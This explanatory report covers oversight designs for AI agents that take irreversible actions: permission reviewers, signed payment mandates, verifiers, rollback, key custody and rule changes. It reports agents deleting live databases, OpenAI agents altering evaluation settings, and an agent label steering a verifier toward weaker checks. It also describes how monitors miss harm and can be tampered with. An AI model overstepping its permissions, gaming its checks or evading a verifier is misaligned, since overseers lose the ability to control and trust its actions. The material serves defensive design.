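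In early tests, the first stage of this reviewer missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A second, slower stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but too readily inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

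That leaves people to make only the few decisions where the stakes are high and consent is unclear. They seem to pay more attention to these decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests, although many of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

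### Cards, holds and instant payments

Card payments already have a provisional layer. When a shop authorizes a payment, the bank reserves the money, which the shop later collects, or "captures". According to Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, the hold usually lasts seven days for an online purchase. The shop can capture less than the full amount, which releases the rest, and if it captures nothing, the hold expires. After capture, the customer's bank can still reverse the payment if there is a dispute, which is called a chargeback. This is compensation, and according to fintechpov it is slow and not guaranteed.

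The hold is the shop's provisional layer, though, and offers the buyer little protection. Once a buyer's agent has authorized $300, the shop decides when to collect it, so the buyer's own check has to come before the authorization. The shop can also lose the hold without noticing. WooCommerce's *Authorize and Capture Guide* warns that the shop's "capture later" setting does not apply to purchases by AI agents unless the shop also turns on manual capture in its Stripe account. Otherwise Stripe collects the money immediately.

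Some payments have neither a hold nor a dependable way to reverse them. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?* describes payments through FedNow and a similar network as final and irrevocable. If the $5,000 in the cost test goes to the wrong account by instant transfer, it is therefore a total loss, while a card payment of the same size might be recoverable.

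A company can send $1 first and ask the supplier to confirm it. This catches a mistyped account number, provided the company uses a phone number it already had, because a thief who supplied both the account and the phone number would confirm the payment.

### Signed mandates

A buyer who will not be present can limit an agent in advance with a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how this works. Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in and is now developing standards for agent payments. Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most $120:

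1. The user signs an "open" mandate with this limit on a screen that runs ordinary software, with no language model involved. The mandate also names the agent's key.
2. The agent finds a pair for $110, and the shop signs the exact offer.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that offer, which contain its hash.
4. The company that provides the card details compares the payment with the user's limit before it releases them. The shop checks the purchase in the same way. Both checks have to run in ordinary code, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.
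5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The agent can search and compare offers freely because the checks apply only to the purchase. The signed records can also help in a dispute. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes them as evidence of what the user authorized and whether the agent stayed within it. They would show that a $190 purchase broke the limit. If the agent bought the wrong size for $110, the records would help the user only if the mandate had specified the size.

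A mandate may weaken the user's position. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* explained in 2022 that US law protected consumers against unauthorized transfers, but not against transfers a scammer had tricked them into authorizing. If a fraudulent shop sells an agent shoes that never arrive, the user's signature on the mandate could count as authorization.

AP2 also forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate for another purchase unless the previous attempt was rejected. But it relies on the shopping agent, the least trusted party in the protocol, to follow this rule. The card provider should therefore keep its own count of purchases, or an agent with a $120 limit could make several $120 purchases.

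### Twelve actions and an emergency

The table applies the four questions to a company's agents. The right answer may change with the amount, the target and the available undo.

| Action | What can happen before the check | Who or what commits it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a public price | The lookup itself | No check needed | No lasting effect |
| Edit a file under version control | The edit itself | Tests or a reviewer, before the edit joins the main version | Cheap to undo |
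| Read a password | Nothing | An exact rule, preferably one that lets another program use the password | The agent can't unread it |
| Send an email to a customer | The agent writes a draft | A rule for the recipient and a second model for the content | Nobody can recall it |
| Reserve a refundable hotel room | The reservation, under a spending limit | A rule for the price and dates, before the free cancellation ends | Cheap to cancel, though others lose the room for a while |
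| Pay a known supplier's invoice | The agent prepares the payment | A rule for the account, amount and duplicates, and a person above a set amount | Exact rules catch many errors |
| Send $5,000 to a new account by instant transfer | The agent prepares the payment | A person who has confirmed the account with the recipient | The payment is final |
| Buy goods by card under a signed mandate | The agent chooses the goods | The card provider and the shop, by exact rules | A chargeback is possible but uncertain |
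| Change the structure of a live database | A trial run on a copy | A person who has seen the result of the trial | Reversing the change may not restore the data |
| Delete a live database | Nothing | A person, followed by a delay before the data disappears | Total loss if the backups fail |
| Grant access to another program | The agent prepares the request | A person, for a limited time | It makes further actions possible |
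| Save a memory from an outside document | The agent keeps it for the current task | A rule for the source and a second model for the content | It can mislead later tasks |
| Freeze payments during a suspected theft | The freeze, for 30 minutes | A rule approved in advance, and a person for any extension | Waiting may cost more than a false alarm |

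## What can still be tampered with

The two-layer design moves trust away from the agent and onto a smaller set of components. *Cordon* relates this idea to the reference monitor, a security design from the 1970s in which one component checks every access. That component has to cover every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to reason about. How well a system resists tampering depends on who can alter each part and how soon somebody would notice. For the invoice agent, the answers might look like this:

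| Part | Who could alter or misuse it | Who would notice, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A payment order in the queue | An administrator, or the agent if it can edit orders as well as add them | The bank, before paying, if the verifier signs each order. Otherwise the company, from its bank statement |
| The supplier file | Anyone with permission to edit it | The real supplier, once the payment is overdue |
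| The verifier's rules | Whoever can install software on its server | Possibly nobody, because every payment still passes |
| The log | The database administrator | Anyone with an outside copy of the root, at the next comparison |
| The bank password | Anyone who can read it | The company, from its bank statement |

Tampering with the verifier's rules is the most dangerous of these. An altered rule makes a bad payment valid, and the log then shows that it passed, whereas an altered payment conflicts with some other record. According to OpenAI, several of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026, which shows that the checking system itself needs protection.

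The eight cases have different weak points:

| Case | Party trusted | Weakest point | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents deleted live databases | The hosting company and whoever stores the credentials | A working credential that the agent can reach | The request and the missing data |
| Atomix holds tool calls until earlier work is finished | The orchestrator and the authors of the adapters | A wrong label that lets an irreversible call run at once | A list of effects that Atomix could not undo, but nothing about calls that bypassed it |
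| Cordon checks a whole task before its effects leave | The transaction manager, the sandbox and the tool descriptions | A missing link between a secret and the text that reveals it | A record of results, links, approvals and released messages |
| Staged releases and STRATUS undo changes that cause failures | The monitoring system and whoever controls the release | A harmful change that sets off no alert | Saved earlier states, and health data that may look normal |
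| Polymarket matches trades on its servers and settles them on a blockchain | The operator and whoever can upgrade the contracts | The check-to-commit gap | Failed settlements on a public blockchain, without the time of the match |
| EigenAI accepts outputs and re-runs them if challenged | The holders of two thirds of the checkers' deposits | Checkers who stop checking | A signed receipt and an encrypted copy of the request and output |
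| Speculative execution drafts actions and keeps those that pass | The verifier, its simulator and the fallback solver | A rule or simulator that omits a danger | In TomasuLLM, a record of each early run |
| Tamper-evident logs record what agents did | Whoever writes the log and guards the credentials | An action that never reaches the log | Proofs for the recorded actions, and no trace of the others |

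### Losing speed or losing the guarantee

A fault that blocks good actions costs time, while a fault that lets bad actions through defeats the guarantee. Many components can fail either way:

| Component | Fault that only costs speed | Fault that defeats the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of a call in Atomix | Too broad | Too narrow |
| Frontier in Atomix | The orchestrator raises it late | The orchestrator raises it early |
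| Verifier | It rejects harmless actions | It approves harmful ones |
| Signing key | The owner loses it | A thief copies it |
| Log | It is offline and the agent has to wait | It is offline and the agent carries on |

The drafting model in speculative execution is unusual because its faults cannot make an action unsafe. Zhou and colleagues varied the quality of the drafts for their battery task from random to nearly as good as the solver's own plan. Better drafts raised the share of solver runs avoided from 24% to 90%, and no run broke a constraint.

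*Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) proves a similar property for a gate that allows an action only if trusted evidence supports every condition. Lowering the trust in a piece of evidence can turn "allow" into "block", but never the reverse. A developer who is unsure about a source can therefore safely mark it as less trusted. The paper acknowledges that the proof does not cover the robustness of the components that supply the evidence. If one of them labels a forged account number as trusted, even a correct gate will let the payment through.

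If the verifier blocks a tenth of all harmless payments, the delays give staff a good reason to switch it off, which would remove the guarantee.

### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring files does not remove copies of what the agent has read. Suppose the invoice agent opens a list of salaries by mistake while looking for a missing purchase order. The verifier rejects the task and the system restores every file, but the salaries are still in the model's context, the text it is working with. The agent may also have saved a summary in its memory, sent it to another agent or used part of it in a web search.

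*Safe to Resume?* (2026) mentions AgentRewind, a system that saves and restores the agent's context together with its environment. Restoring them would remove the salaries from the context, but not from another company's search log.

Restoring the context can also make an agent forget something it needs to remember. *ACRFence* (2026) tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. The agent verified an irreversible action and then carried it out, and the test restored a checkpoint saved between those two steps. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials, but never in ten runs without a checkpoint. A repeated payment may carry a new reference number, so the bank cannot recognize it as a duplicate. The test was small and used only one model, but the cause is plain, since the restored agent does not remember acting.

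A restored agent may likewise hold an approval that it has already used. *ACRFence* therefore forbids repeating an irreversible effect after a restore or reusing a credential. Both rules require a record that rollback doesn't change. For the invoice agent, the list of sent payments must stay outside the checkpoint, and the verifier must assign the reference numbers. This adds one lookup per payment and requires a separate approval whenever the company really owes the same amount twice.

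Stored memories are harder to clean up. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* offer any rollback mechanism. A deleted fact may survive in logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts, other agents' memories and learned procedures. One design in the survey withdraws everything derived from a deleted record, then restores only the parts that pass a new check. This requires knowing which entries came from which, but summarizing often destroys that information. A thorough cleanup also discards useful lessons, such as where a supplier's purchase orders are filed.

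Keeping secrets out of the provisional layer is usually easier. A separate program can use passwords on the agent's behalf. The company can also issue separate credentials for each kind of task, so that the invoice agent can open purchase orders but not salary records. Somebody then has to maintain these permissions, and the agent will sometimes stop because it can't open a file it needs.

A leak to an outsider breaks any promise of confidentiality, because no later check can undo the leak. It does not affect a promise such as "no money goes to an account that is not on file".

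### Harm divided among commits

Cordon can catch harm that is spread over several steps of one task, but each new task starts a new transaction. Suppose its policy blocks any task that deletes more than 100 files. A cleanup agent that misjudges which files are old could delete 90 in each nightly task. After 50 nights, 4,500 files would be gone and every task would have passed, although the archive's owner probably wanted the rule to prevent this kind of loss.

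As with unreviewed payments, the remedy is to limit the total for whatever is at risk, rather than for each task. For example, the archive might allow 200 deletions in any seven days, whichever agents request them. If nobody notices the faulty cleanup for 12 weeks, the loss is still at most 2,400 files. The limit gives people time to notice the fault, but someone still has to check for it.

Zhang's PunkGo has a budget that works across several agents. A user can give an agent an "envelope", which lists the permitted targets and actions and sets a budget. The agent can pass a smaller envelope to another agent, up to the limit of what it has left. To cap the total, the system also has to deduct the new envelope's budget from the first agent's when the agent hands it out.

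PunkGo's budget, however, measures activity, which is a poor guide to harm. In the current version, running a command uses 25 units plus an amount based on the length of its output. If neither prints any output, a command that deletes a whole archive uses no more of the budget than one that deletes a single file. A useful limit would count the files, dollars or customer records affected.

Such a limit requires every agent to consult a shared counter before it commits. If the counter fails, the agents must either stop or continue without a limit. Legitimate work will also reach the limit at busy times, such as the end of the financial year, and will then have to wait for a person.

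Some combinations of commits are harmful even though they don't add up to a large number. For example, one commit might create an account for a temporary worker, and another might give all temporary workers access to the payroll. Xia and colleagues cite a similar problem with two Ethereum standards in their survey of agents on blockchains. One standard lets a program serve as an account, and the other lets an ordinary account run program code. A security analysis found that the two together allow attacks that neither allows alone.

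To catch such a combination, the verifier has to check both the change and the state it would produce. A rule that no temporary account may read the payroll would block whichever of the two commits came last. Checking the resulting state takes more computation and catches only combinations that somebody has anticipated.

### A verifier that relies on the agent's description

Suppose the verifier applies stricter checks to new suppliers, but relies on the agent to report whether a supplier is new. The agent's label then determines which checks apply, so a payment to a new supplier labeled "renewal of an existing contract" avoids the stricter ones, whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

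CommitGate, a system described in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), gets these facts from whoever owns the authorization records. The agent proposes an action and may name the records that supposedly authorize it, and a trusted adapter then fetches the authorization. CommitGate checks that the authorization is genuine and still current, and that it covers this exact action. It checks again at the moment of the commit, while a lock prevents changes.

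*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) also limits the model to proposing actions. A small program checks a condition before each action, carries out the action and checks another condition afterwards. A plan with an unsafe step fails at that step. Developers write the conditions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

An exact check can still give the wrong result if the facts it uses are wrong. Blockchain programs get outside facts, such as prices, from a service called an oracle. Xia and colleagues report that a wrongly configured oracle cost a system called Moonwell $1.78 million. Polymarket also relies on an oracle to determine which shares pay out, as Shen and colleagues explain. If that oracle reports the wrong outcome, the wrong person gets paid even though the trade was settled correctly.

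The guarantee fails if the verifier relies on false facts. Fetching the facts from their owners is a smaller problem, because it mostly just slows the action down. A developer has to connect the verifier to every owner's system, and if one of those systems is offline, the action has to wait.

### A verifier that makes the same mistakes

Where no exact rule exists, the verifier is often another language model. The chance that a task ends in harm is then

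P(harm) = P(agent errs) × P(reviewer misses it | agent errs)

The share of an agent's mistakes that its reviewer misses is easy to misjudge. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 of 100 tasks, and its reviewer missed 10% of the mistakes in a standard test. If the reviewer missed the agent's mistakes at the same rate, 1 task in 1,000 would end in harm. But if the agent and the reviewer run on the same model, an ambiguous instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other. If the reviewer missed 60% of the agent's mistakes, 6 tasks in 1,000 would end in harm. The operator should therefore test the reviewer on mistakes that the agent has actually made.

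If the agent and its reviewer both accept a harmful action, the guarantee fails without a visible conflict because the log records an approval. A reviewer from a different developer may help, though models trained on similar text can share errors. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions, and any of them can stop an action, together they will block about 14% of harmless actions.

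A person can look for shared mistakes by examining a random sample of approved actions, but this may take a long time. If 6 in 1,000 tasks end in harm and a person examines 2% of them, they will find the first harmful one after about 8,300 tasks on average, even if they recognize every mistake. This delay is another reason for using exact rules to approve or reject actions wherever possible.

### Who holds the keys

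*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes a blockchain key as a bearer asset, which, like cash, works for whoever holds it. The keys that protect an agent system have the same weakness, because a signature proves only that somebody used the key. A thief can use the verifier's key to release unchecked payments, or the log's key to sign a false history.

One defense is to divide the key among several holders. Suppose there are five shares, any three of which can sign, and each has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 1 in 100,000. But if an administrator backs up all five shares to the same cloud account, a single break-in can expose them all. Dividing the key also means that three people have to respond to every request, and if three of the five holders lose their shares, nobody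 can sign.

That delay is acceptable for changing the rules, but not for every small payment. For routine work, the agent can have a weaker key with a spending limit and an expiry date, two of the restrictions Xia and colleagues list. An expiry date alone does not limit a fast agent well. At ten calls per second, a stolen key that lasts one minute allows 600 calls. *Always-On Agents* describes a scheme that limits the number of uses instead, so a thief with a 20-use key can make at most 20 calls, however quickly they make them.

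### Who can change the rules

An attacker who can replace the verifier doesn't need to steal its key. Hacking Distributed raised this problem in 2017 about 0x, an exchange that planned to let its token holders vote on changes to its contract, which were meant to take effect without each user's consent. If a simple majority was enough, someone could buy more than half of the tokens and vote for a new contract that sent them everyone's assets. The attack was hypothetical because 0x had not yet published its voting rules.

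Polymarket used a similar power for a good purpose in April 2026, when it replaced its exchange contracts to remove one way of canceling trades. Whoever controls such an upgrade could also use it to add a new way.

Several safeguards make an upgrade harder to misuse. The person who writes a change should not be able to approve it alone, and the system can announce the change days before it takes effect so that users can inspect it or withdraw their money. Each log entry can include a hash of the rules in force at the time, so an auditor can detect a temporary change. Tools need similar protection because their providers can alter them. *Always-On Agents* describes a design that ties each permission to a signed version of the tool's description, so the permission lapses if the description changes.

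The notice period creates a risk when the change repairs a security flaw, because the notice makes the flaw public and attackers may have seven days to exploit it. The company can reduce this risk by letting any single key holder pause new commits, while still requiring several holders and the full wait to change the rules. Someone who misuses the pause can slow the system down but cannot get a bad payment approved.

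People who control both the rules and the log can still rewrite the log's history unless an outsider keeps copies of its root and compares them. Keeping copies is easy, but someone has to be willing to compare them. Even then, outsiders have no record of entries added since the last copy, so a company that sends one every hour can rewrite up to an hour of entries.
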